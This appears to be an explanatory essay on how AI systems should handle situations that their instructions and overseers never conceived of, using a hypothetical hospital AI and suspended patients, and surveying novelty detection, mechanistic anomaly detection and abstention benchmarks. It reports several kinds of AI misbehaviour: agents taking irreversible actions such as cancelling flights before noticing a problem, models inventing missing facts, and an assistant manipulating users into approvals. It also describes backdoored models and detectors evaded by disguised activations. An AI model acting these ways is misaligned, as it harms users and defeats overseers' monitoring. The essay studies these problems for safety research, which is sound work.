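# Extrapolating intended behavior to situations beyond human overseers' concepts

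## Situations for which instructions and overseers have no concept

Extrapolating intended behavior means working out what an AI system should do in situations that the people who wrote its instructions never considered. Judges and doctors have long faced a version of this task when dealing with inventions that existing rules did not mention, such as the telephone or the ventilator. The task is harder when the system knows more than its overseers, because it may encounter things for which they have no concept, and so no wishes that it could look up.

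In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs a hospital under one firm instruction, never to stop treating a living patient or take a living patient's organs. While looking for ways to protect people after a stroke, the system discovers a process that halts all heart and brain activity for years and can usually restart it. Soon forty patients are in this state. They have no pulse, breath or brain activity, so they are dead by the usual signs, but most will eventually recover and go home. Another patient needs a kidney, and the system must decide whether the forty are alive.

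Extreme cold already produces a brief version of the process. When body temperature falls to about 75 degrees Fahrenheit, the heart stops and the brain flatlines very soon after, yet doctors can sometimes revive such people, according to The New Republic's *Cryogenic Preservation Is Changing What It Means to Be Dead*. A doctor can treat a hypothermia victim as alive for an afternoon without any theory of what she is, but a hospital that keeps someone in that state for six years, while other patients need kidneys, needs such a theory.

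Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of death to apply here. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, writes that a person in suspended animation "seems neither alive nor dead". If so, the instruction does not protect the ward. Another option is to call people dead only when their condition is irreversible. *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death* describes an odd consequence of this rule: once medicine might some day revive frozen bodies, doctors could declare almost nobody dead except the victims of explosions, collisions and the like, and millions or billions would count as alive for centuries. In the hospital, the rule would make a patient's status today depend on whether a restart works in 2040.

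### Four kinds of gap

An *overseer* is a person or institution entitled to instruct, correct or stop an AI system. Here the overseers are the hospital's directors, its ethics committee and perhaps a regulator. The *specification* is whatever states the desired behavior, whether written principles, instructions, training examples or a reward function (a numerical score that training pushes the system to raise). An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties that a person or system uses to describe the world. A *gap* is a situation for which the specification and the overseers give no settled answer, and some gaps are much worse than others.

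The mildest gap in an instruction is a *missing detail*. For example, someone asks a neighbor to feed the cat but forgets to say which of the two tins to use. The neighbor can find out with one phone call.

In an *unfamiliar instance*, an existing concept applies, but the system has never met such a case. For example, a child who has only seen Labradors might meet a hairless dog, and any adult could tell her what it is. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that trains on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass, and learns to tell white from green instead of wolves from foxes. It also cites a system meant to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that had instead learned to detect the chest drains used to treat it. In both cases, people already had the concepts needed to give the right answer, but the system had not learned them.

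A *splintered concept* is one whose defining features used to occur together but no longer do. The AI literature calls the process *model splintering*. For example, a school form has one line for "mother", but one woman may have supplied the egg, another carried the pregnancy, and a third may be raising the child. The best-documented case is death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, the traditional test (no response, no breath, no pulse for some minutes) relied on the assumption that brain, heart and lungs fail together. In the 1950s, mechanical ventilation let a body with a fatal brain injury keep its heartbeat. As Marchiori and Scharp (2024) explain in *What is conceptual disruption?*, such a patient was dead by one criterion, because he did not breathe on his own, but not by another, because his heart was beating. Franklin and colleagues give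 the example of a police AI that defines death as the heart stopping and would therefore arrest heart transplant surgeons.

Last, the overseers may have a *missing concept*, meaning that they don't yet have a concept for the thing that matters. Marchiori and Scharp's example is privacy. People in the nineteenth century could speak of dignity, liberty and confidentiality, but none of those words quite covered the effect of sensationalist newspapers' photography on the people photographed. The new concept dates from around 1890. A missing concept need not cause any hesitation. When astronomers hypothesized planet-like bodies around other stars, everyone agreed that these were not planets, since planets by definition orbited the sun, and nobody mistook them for moons, but the right category did not exist. A system that looks for gaps only by monitoring its own uncertainty would miss a case like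 that.

The suspended patients are mainly a case of a splintered concept, because a still heart and a still brain used to guarantee that a person would never come back and no longer do. If DeGrazia is right, they are also a case of a missing concept. Disagreements over which label applies are normal. Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, grants that where one observer sees a missing concept, another will see a clash between existing ones. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong put small changes of circumstance and wholesale changes of ontology on a single continuum. Hopster also points out that the same novelty can disturb one community and leave another unmoved, so whether a gap exists always depends on who the overseers are. For example, legal rights for a river upset Western ideas of legal personhood far more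 than Māori ones.

Each label corresponds to a different remedy. Asking a question supplies a missing detail, and better learning handles an unfamiliar instance. For a splintered concept, somebody has to choose which of the old features mattered. If the concept is missing, somebody has to come up with the idea before anyone can choose.

### Missing facts and missing judgments

In 2011, physicists on the OPERA project measured some neutrinos traveling faster than light. For a while, nobody knew whether "faster than light" truly applied to these particles. The doubt ended when a fibre optic cable turned out to be badly attached. Marchiori and Scharp use the episode to show that people can be uncertain whether a concept applies even when nothing is wrong with the concept.

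The doubt about the ward is of a different sort, and decision theory has a convenient way to show how. An agent that weighs an action $a$ adds up, over every state $s$ that might follow, the probability of that state times its value:

$$EV(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Information changes $P$. For example, the system might learn that restarts fail in 2% of cases, or in 40%. But if nobody has ever formed a view on what it is worth to keep a suspended person intact for six years, then $U$ has no value for that state, and scanning the patient won't provide one.

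Uncertainty about what the overseers want is still factual as long as they do want something, because the system can ask the committee for its view. If the committee has no view, its members will either have no answer or make one up on the spot. Facts can also change judgments, and a committee that learns that suspension erases memory might well think differently about the ward. But facts cannot settle the matter without a further premise about what people ought to do, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. A system that misses this will keep collecting data indefinitely or, worse, will treat the missing judgment as a value of zero and call in the surgeon.

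### Why stronger systems meet more gaps

A system that only books appointments will rarely face anything harder than a missing detail. The hospital system has to deal with suspended patients because it was able to invent suspension. A system that invents more will produce more such cases, possibly faster than committees can decide them. It may also describe patients in terms that doctors do not share. Suppose its best model of a body tracks how intact the connections between brain cells are but has no entry for "alive". Before it can follow the instruction, the system must work out what "alive" corresponds to in that model.

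Finally, a widely used system changes the conditions that its instructions were written for. In *The Specification Trap* (2026; first version December 2025), Spizzirri generalizes this, claiming that "any static encoding of values will misfit future contexts" that the system's own operation creates. Spizzirri distinguishes this problem from inputs that differ statistically from the training data. More data can in principle fix the latter, but when the concepts themselves shift, new preference data is still expressed in the old terms.

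In the paper's first example, developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that do not match its internal processing. "Transparency" could now mean giving clear explanations or giving accurate ones, and more human ratings will not distinguish the two, because raters cannot reliably tell the difference. In the second example, an assistant learns to get explicit approval before doing anything consequential. Users grow attached to it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. The training encouraged this attachment because trusting users are easier to assist.

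These examples are weaker evidence than Spizzirri takes them to be. People could tell a clear explanation from a true one long before language models existed, and courts have long set aside agreements that one party got through undue influence. The overseers had these concepts, but the encoding captured only part of them. That is a real failure, though a sufficiently careful author could have written the rest down in advance.

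Some concepts still fit new situations. Franklin and colleagues hold that concepts with a full mathematical formulation never splinter, and "4,000 milligrams" will surely mean the same in a century. But this exempts few instructions, because an instruction has to connect the number to the world, and that connection can break. In their own example, an AI that must minimize carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors may interfere with the sensors. Hopster gives better examples. "Cybersecurity", "digital well-being" and "genetic privacy" all extended old concepts to new situations, apparently without leaving a gap. Marchiori and Scharp go further and note that a concept can contain a falsehood and still be useful. For example, people can run trains while assuming that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer, which is false according to physics.

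A fixed text could also defer to a judgment that is not fixed, for instance "do what the ethics committee then in office decides". Spizzirri replies to such proposals that the procedure needs a specification too, and that the same drift can affect it. For example, if two committee members were among the suspended patients, it would be unclear whether they still had a vote.

Spizzirri calls the prediction "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty", and says it would be refuted by a system with a fixed target and fixed concepts that stayed aligned as its abilities, surroundings and autonomy expanded. An earlier version of the paper listed continual updating among the solutions that fail. In the later version, Spizzirri accepts as partially correct the objection that continual updating avoids the problem, and replies only that each retraining installs a new target that stays fixed until the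 next. Spizzirri proposes instead an "open specification" that would revise its own concepts in constant contact with human moral practice, but concedes that the charge that this is so far a placeholder has force.

So "any" is too strong. A fixed text may be enough for a narrow tool for as long as anyone uses it, and Spizzirri more or less accepts this, requiring only a correct specification, monitoring and containment for tools. But if a system has wide powers and years to use them, some terms in its instructions will very likely stop fitting the situations it meets, and nobody can list those terms beforehand. Even this weaker claim means that designers have to plan how the system should behave when its instructions don't fit.

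### What a gap takes away from supervision

Much work on controlling strong AI systems assumes that a right answer exists, even if it is hard to find. In iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising a system more capable than its overseers, people break a hard question into parts that they can judge with help from a weaker system, then train the next system on the results. Spizzirri observes that the human's judgment in one round becomes the target for the next. This works as long as the human has a judgment to pass on. Breaking up "may the surgeon take this kidney?" will produce the question "is the patient alive?", and if the overseers' concept of being alive doesn't settle that, breaking it up further only moves the problem to the smaller questions.

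The lack of a correct answer also makes it hard to predict how training will generalize. Researchers can check whether a classifier recognizes a wolf on a lawn, because the image has a correct label. But two hospital systems could agree about every patient in the training records and disagree about everyone on the suspended ward, and the records would give no reason to prefer either system. Testing is just as hard, because testers have no correct answers to compare with the system's decisions. They can at most check whether the system noticed that the answers were missing, and what it did to the patients in the meantime.

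### Where the problem came from, and the order of work

The problem entered AI research through examples from physics. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent whose goal is to maintain a temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent's model is replaced with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, the goal may no longer mean anything. De Blanc suggested translating the goal by matching states of the new model to states of the old. He also raised the possibility of giving an agent values for only some states, which leaves the same blank in $U$, and having it generalize to the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gave the example of a machine whose goal is to make diamonds, which looks exact until carbon atoms turn out to have parts. Armstrong's model splintering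 then extended the concern from fundamental physics to nearly everything, including the ordinary legal and medical vocabulary whose "open texture" philosophers of law had been discussing for decades.

The hospital system first has to notice that suspension is not just another kind of coma, and that "living" now has more than one reading. Next it has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the doctors' idea of a living patient, and work out the ways that idea could extend to the suspended people. The man two floors down is getting worse, so it also needs an interim rule. The obvious candidate is to leave the suspended people as they are, even though the delay harms him. The system must decide whether to take the question to the committee and, if so, how to explain it to people who have never needed the concept. Then a court, a medical body or, as some propose, a later AI system has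 to settle the question, and someone has to test how the hospital system applies the ruling to the next strange case.

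## Detecting that a situation is new

Most research on noticing unfamiliar situations is called *out-of-distribution detection*. It aims to flag inputs that don't come from the distribution of data a model learned from. Nearly every method scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more unfamiliar inputs also produces more false alarms. Researchers usually summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

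An input can be "foreign" to a model in two ways. A picture of a cat may be blurred or drawn as a cartoon, but "cat" is still the right label. Or a model that has learned only cats and dogs may be shown an airplane, so none of its labels is right. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular detectors do not really measure either.

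### What the usual detectors compute

The simplest detector uses *output confidence*. A classifier gives each label $c$ a probability for the input $x$, and the detector raises an alarm if the highest of these, $\max_c p(c \mid x)$, is low. But low confidence only means that no label stands out. That also happens with familiar inputs, such as photographs with several objects in them, while an unfamiliar input can happen to fit one label very well. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models and found that thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones.

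They found the same with text. BART, a fairly small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. At the same kind of threshold, the detector classed as familiar over 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and over 92% from another. A detector that ignored its input would pass 95%. The first result is less damning than it looks, because that dataset poses the same question about different sentences, and a model that can answer it should be confident.

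Other detectors measure *distance in feature space*. They take the list of numbers $e(x)$ that the model computes just before its output and compare it with the lists for the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for label $c$, and $\Sigma$ records how the features vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training examples hardly vary. The detector misses any difference that the model never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Even when useful features exist, irrelevant ones make them harder to use. Keeping only the relevant features raised the AUROC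 by more than 10 points on average, but which ones were relevant depended on the foreign data, which nobody has in advance.

An *ensemble* is a set of models that learn the same task from the same data but end up with somewhat different parameters $\theta$. Its total uncertainty about the label $y$ splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

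$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model, and $I(y;\theta)$ measures how much the models disagree. Disagreement ought to be high where the data ran out. However, as the training data grows, the models converge and disagree less about everything, foreign inputs included. Li and colleagues found that a detector of this kind got worse as they gave it more familiar data. In the hospital, a dozen models that learned from the same records would all have learned that a patient with no pulse and no brain activity is dead. (Researchers can also train classifiers to differ on purpose, but that is more useful for working out how a concept might extend.)

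The obvious fixes only partly work. Developers can train a model to be unsure about a collection of foreign examples, which improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. They can also add a label for "anything else". When Li and colleagues taught a model this label using cups and skyscrapers, the label worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice. Detection improves slowly with model size. The largest model tested still had over 5% error on a hard image benchmark, because some foreign images had the same features as familiar ones. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, a paper on clinical decision support, points out that distance methods return a single score, which can itself be overconfident.

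### Why density models rate foreign data as likely

A *density model* estimates $p(x)$, how probable the input itself is under the training data, and flags improbable inputs. This method can miss new kinds of input. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles. Similarly, models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing.

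Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame small errors of estimation. Suppose there are 1,000,000 real images, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign ones that should have a probability of zero. A model gets nearly everything right but moves 1% of the total probability from the real images to the foreign ones. Each real image then has the probability on the left, and each foreign image the one on the right:

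$$\frac{0.99}{1{,}000{,}000} < \frac{0.01}{10{,}000}$$

The model now assigns every foreign image a higher probability than any real one, although 99% of the images it generates are real. The usual measure of a model's quality, the average log-probability of real images, falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images of house numbers, which are smooth, may be like the 10,000 foreign images, because there are far fewer possible smooth images than textured ones.

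A rival explanation is that even a perfect model would fail, because a highly probable input can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every run has about 75 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging atypical inputs, even if their probability is high. Zhang and colleagues find this arbitrary, because replacing one sequence in the typical set with all heads gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. The explanation also requires that an image of a house number could in principle come from the training distribution of animals and vehicles. They find this hard to believe, though they admit that nobody can test it. They suspect that typicality tests, when they work, do so by compensating for estimation errors.

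Better estimation might not be enough either. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that densities depend on how the data are described, so they cannot identify anomalies without further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density under one description has zero density under all of them. But this doesn't help with inputs that are merely rare. For those, Li and colleagues point out, a detector needs the ratio $p(x \mid \text{foreign})/p(x)$, and the density model supplies only the denominator.

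### When detection is impossible

A test for foreign inputs depends on someone specifying what "foreign" might include. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any test that scores one input at a time, there are foreign sources that it detects no better than guessing would, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar data. This happens because the score reduces a complicated input to one number. For example, familiar data might form a round cloud of points, where probability depends only on distance from the center. A foreign source could put all its points on one diagonal line, with the same spread of distances from the center, and each point would get an ordinary score. A batch of points would reveal the line, which is one reason to examine the forty suspended patients together.

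Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar examples alone, and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). By foreign inputs they mean ones whose correct label never appeared in training. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm $A$ satisfies the following for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions $D$ under consideration:

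$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

$S$ is a sample of $n$ training examples, $R_D$ is the expected error, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that the algorithm can choose from. In words, with enough examples the algorithm's expected error gets arbitrarily close to that of the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, at the same rate for all the pairs.

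If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial $\mathcal{H}$, because familiar and foreign data may overlap, and then the same input could have come from either. Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detection is not learnable when $\mathcal{H}$ has limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension", which normally guarantees that a classifier can learn), any input could count as foreign, and there is no cap on how many different inputs can count as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it gives little practical reassurance.

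Detection can be learnable under stronger assumptions. If there are only finitely many familiar distributions, it is learnable exactly when a single classifier can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on every foreign source at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the standard by letting the algorithm take as many examples as it needs, with no limit fixed beforehand. Even then, assuming only that familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap is not enough. This result disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Under that assumption, no learning rule can guarantee an error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of foreign inputs. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error of $\alpha$,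 so if one input in ten thousand is foreign, the best possible guarantee improves on that error by 0.01%.

Detection becomes learnable under the relaxed standard if a known minimum distance separates familiar from foreign data. The algorithm draws a ball of that radius around every training example and treats everything inside the balls as familiar. If the familiar data also has a limited extent, a fixed number of examples is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results when familiar and foreign data do not overlap and one of the two densities changes smoothly. These assumptions may well hold for cats and airplanes. But a suspended patient and a corpse produce the same flat lines on heart and brain monitors, so the distance between their readings is zero.

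### Detectors for language models

It is harder to say what counts as foreign to a large language model because, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, these models are trained on text from much of the web. One answer is to define the familiar more narrowly. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that compares how likely a text is under a model fine-tuned for one job and under the original model. The original model's likelihood is a rough substitute for the likelihood under "anything else", the missing half of the ratio above. *Domain Restriction* instead trains a small extra model on how the language model's internal activations change from layer to layer, and flags unusual sequences.

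Watching activations is also the usual approach in *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which aims to detect when a model produces an answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small by 2026 standards. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what normal activations look like from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

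The results depended heavily on the model and the task. One detector that also had access to the unlabeled test questions averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama. On every non-arithmetic task, Llama's average was below 0.8, and often close to chance. Using many names instead of two made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that detectors in the original setup had partly been picking up on the name "Alice". Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not yet for high-stakes ones.

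A model can also learn to disguise its activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use them. The method makes many slightly altered copies of a model's parameters and records how the loss (a measure of error) changes on a set of trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the new input. If both rely on the same internal mechanisms, the losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation triggers an alarm. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with several types of hidden trigger for bad behavior, including models built to disguise their activations. The evidence on foreign data is preliminary and comes only from image models.

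Systems in use may have no detector. *Agentic genomics* warns that current AI agents will apply a cell classifier trained on healthy tissue to diseased tissue and report the result without mentioning the mismatch. The paper adds that experienced human analysts often catch such problems by intuition.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and 100 of them are true gaps. A detector with 95% sensitivity catches 95. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 decisions, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

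For half of the alarms to be real, there must be as many false ones as true ones. With a false-alarm rate of $f$, that means:

$$999{,}900 \times f = 95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.000095 = 0.0095\%$$

This is about one false alarm per 10,500 ordinary decisions, roughly a hundred times better than the original 1%.

Published detectors are probably a long way from this. The confidence detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed over 60% of foreign inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, they would produce 49,995 false alarms here and fewer than 40 real ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.98, an average of 2% of ordinary decisions, or about 20,000 a day, look more suspicious than a given gap. A detector with that AUROC might rank most gaps at the very top and a few at the bottom, which would make it far more useful than one that ranks every gap below about 20,000 ordinary decisions.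 AUROC alone can't distinguish the two, so developers should report how many gaps a detector catches at very low false-alarm rates.

Combining detectors could help a great deal. If a decision were flagged only when two detectors like the one in the example both raised an alarm, and their errors were independent, about 90 gaps would be flagged, along with 100 false alarms. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were easy for one kind of detector were usually easy for the others, which suggests that they also miss the same cases. Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer their method partly as a complement to activation-based ones, in the hope that it makes different mistakes. Grouping alarms also reduces the work of reviewing them, since ninety alarms about the suspended ward may all raise the same question.

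### New data and new concepts

These calculations assume that a detector responds to gaps, but the methods above respond to unusual data or unusual processing, and a gap need not involve either. Data can also be unusual when there is no gap. If the hospital buys monitors that report in different units, every reading may look foreign, but nobody will wonder whether the patients are alive. Nor will anyone wonder this about a patient whose organs are all on the opposite side of the body, though that patient is a striking statistical outlier.

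The suspended patients are the opposite case. If the system sees only their vital signs, they look like thousands of people in its records, all of whom were dead. The only change is that these readings no longer rule out recovery. The system's confidence will be high, the members of an ensemble will agree, and a density model will find nothing unusual because the patients' features are close to those of dead patients. Mechanistic anomaly detection may miss them too, because the system could be applying the same test for death that it applies to everyone.

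A fuller chart would help, since it would include the suspension procedure, which a detector might well flag. But the alarm would be the same as the one for the new monitors. It could also stop once the developers retrain the system on a year of charts from the ward, because suspended patients would then be familiar data, even if the ethics committee had never decided whether they are alive.

No published benchmark appears to test whether a model notices that a concept has splintered or is missing. The dogs and house numbers in the image experiments were only unfamiliar instances. *OODBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text answer correctly on unusual images. GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored 86.7 on familiar images and 74.9 and 58.9 on two unusual sets. These scores measure how well a model handles new data, not whether it notices a question that nobody has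 settled. In the experiments with hidden triggers and the Alice and Bob prompts, the experimenters planted the new behavior themselves. Benchmarks for asking clarifying questions or declining to answer come closer, but they are about what an instruction leaves open.

A detector for splintered concepts would have to check whether features that used to occur together still do. The hospital system predicts that a patient with no heartbeat or brain activity will go home in six years, and its records contain no such patient. Each half of that prediction is ordinary on its own, so the detector has to check the two together. It also needs information that "alive" depended on both.

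## Detecting that an instruction has more than one reading

An instruction can be ambiguous even when nothing about the situation is unusual. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells a payroll agent (an AI model that can act through software tools) to give Sarah a $500 bonus. The company employs Sarah Jones and Sarah Smith. A detector of unfamiliar data would have nothing to flag, since many companies employ two Sarahs. The agent has to notice that the instruction has two readings and that the money would go to a different person under each.

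To check for this, a system can list the plausible readings of an instruction, find the best action under each, and raise an alarm only if those actions differ. In the notation of decision theory, each reading $r$ comes with its own values $U_r$, and the best action under it is:

$$a^*_r = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U_r(s)$$

If $a^*_r$ is the same for every reading, the ambiguity doesn't matter for this decision.

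In the hospital, "living" might mean that a patient has heart or brain activity now, or that she can still recover. Both readings forbid taking a kidney from someone in an ordinary coma who is likely to wake up, and both allow taking a donated kidney from someone who died in a car crash. For a suspended patient, the activity reading allows the operation and the recovery reading forbids it, so only this case triggers an alarm, even though the word is ambiguous in all three.

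The weak point is the list of readings. If it is too short, it may leave out the one the overseers would have chosen, but if it is too long, the system will flag almost every instruction, because almost anything can be read a second way. The system therefore needs a rule for how plausible a reading must be to count.

### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks for help

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing such a cutoff. It turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to build KnowNo, an early system for deciding when a robot should consult a person. KnowNo works directly with possible actions, without first listing readings of the instruction.

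Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. To reach a success rate of 85%, KnowNo works roughly as follows:

1. The developers collect 400 calibration cases. In each, a language model proposes four actions, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and a person marks the correct one.
2. The model gives each action $y$ in case $x$ a confidence $f(x)_y$. The case's score is $1 - f(x)_y$ for the correct action, so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
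3. The developers sort the 400 scores and pick the one at position $\lceil 401 \times 0.85 \rceil = 341$, counting from the lowest. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. In a new case, KnowNo keeps every action that the model is confident enough about:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat{q}\,\}$$

If one action remains, the robot does it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If $\hat{q}$ is 0.70, for example, the cutoff is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, both pass, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90, it is the only option that passes, so the robot goes ahead.

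The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions. The chance that it is no higher than $\hat{q}$ is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever that happens the correct action is in the set. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cutoff, to allow for an unlucky choice of calibration cases.)

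This argument holds even if the model is poor. In a kitchen task, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labeled D and E. KnowNo still reached its target with GPT-3.5, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. Even with PaLM 2, a robot arm asked for help at least once in 92% of trials when it sorted food according to preferences it had only partly been told. It made correct plans in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help.

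Having two actions left isn't always a problem. If someone asks for a soda and a Coke and a Sprite are on the table, either will do. Ren and colleagues extended the guarantee to such cases by requiring only that the set contain at least one acceptable action.

### Why the guarantee fails in a real gap

The ranking argument holds only if the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the hospital calibrated its system on 400 of last year's decisions, none of them would have involved a suspended patient. The model might be 97% confident that a body without a pulse or brain activity is a possible organ donor. The set would then have one member and the system would go ahead, even though the calibration doesn't show how often this kind of decision is wrong.

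Including some suspended patients in the calibration data wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If suspended patients made up 1% of cases, the system could be wrong about every one of them and still be right 85% of the time overall. Developers could calibrate on suspended patients alone, but then someone would have to label the correct action in each case, and the ethics committee hasn't decided what that is.

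Asking for help has the same difficulty. Ren and colleagues assume that the person will pick the correct action if it is in the set. That is reasonable for someone who knows which bowl she meant. But a doctor who has never thought about suspension may pick something anyway, and the robot would then be counted as successful only because it did what she picked.

### Models that doubt and answer anyway

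Language models often fail at the easier task of not answering when a question plainly lacks the information needed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

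Larger models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining, and training models to reason made them worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics, where they were otherwise more accurate. When the researchers deleted facts needed to solve a problem, the models often invented replacements. The likely cause is that this training rewards correct final answers, so a model gets no reward for pointing out that a question has no answer.

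The models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognize that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. According to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), models often identify an ambiguity when asked about it but answer directly when not asked. So part of the problem is getting models to act on what they have detected. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped in AbstentionBench, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

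The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but agents built on newer ones have similar trouble. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should carry out one and stop at the other. It has to get both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models scored 51% when an instruction left out a necessary value and 39% when it could mean more than one action.

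In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only partway through, 74% of these agents' failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. Some agents canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Models that completed the ordinary version of a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop when given the paired version that called for it.

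### Unclear targets, goals and rules

The kind of ambiguity also matters. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a software project. When the target was clear, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when several objects fitted the description. The agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but not consistently as the user's intention became vaguer. In one setup, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level.

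Ji and colleagues explain that when an instruction's target is unclear, an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, whereas a vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about. If so, an agent should find it particularly hard to form a question about a splintered or missing concept. The possible damage also had little effect on whether the agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems.

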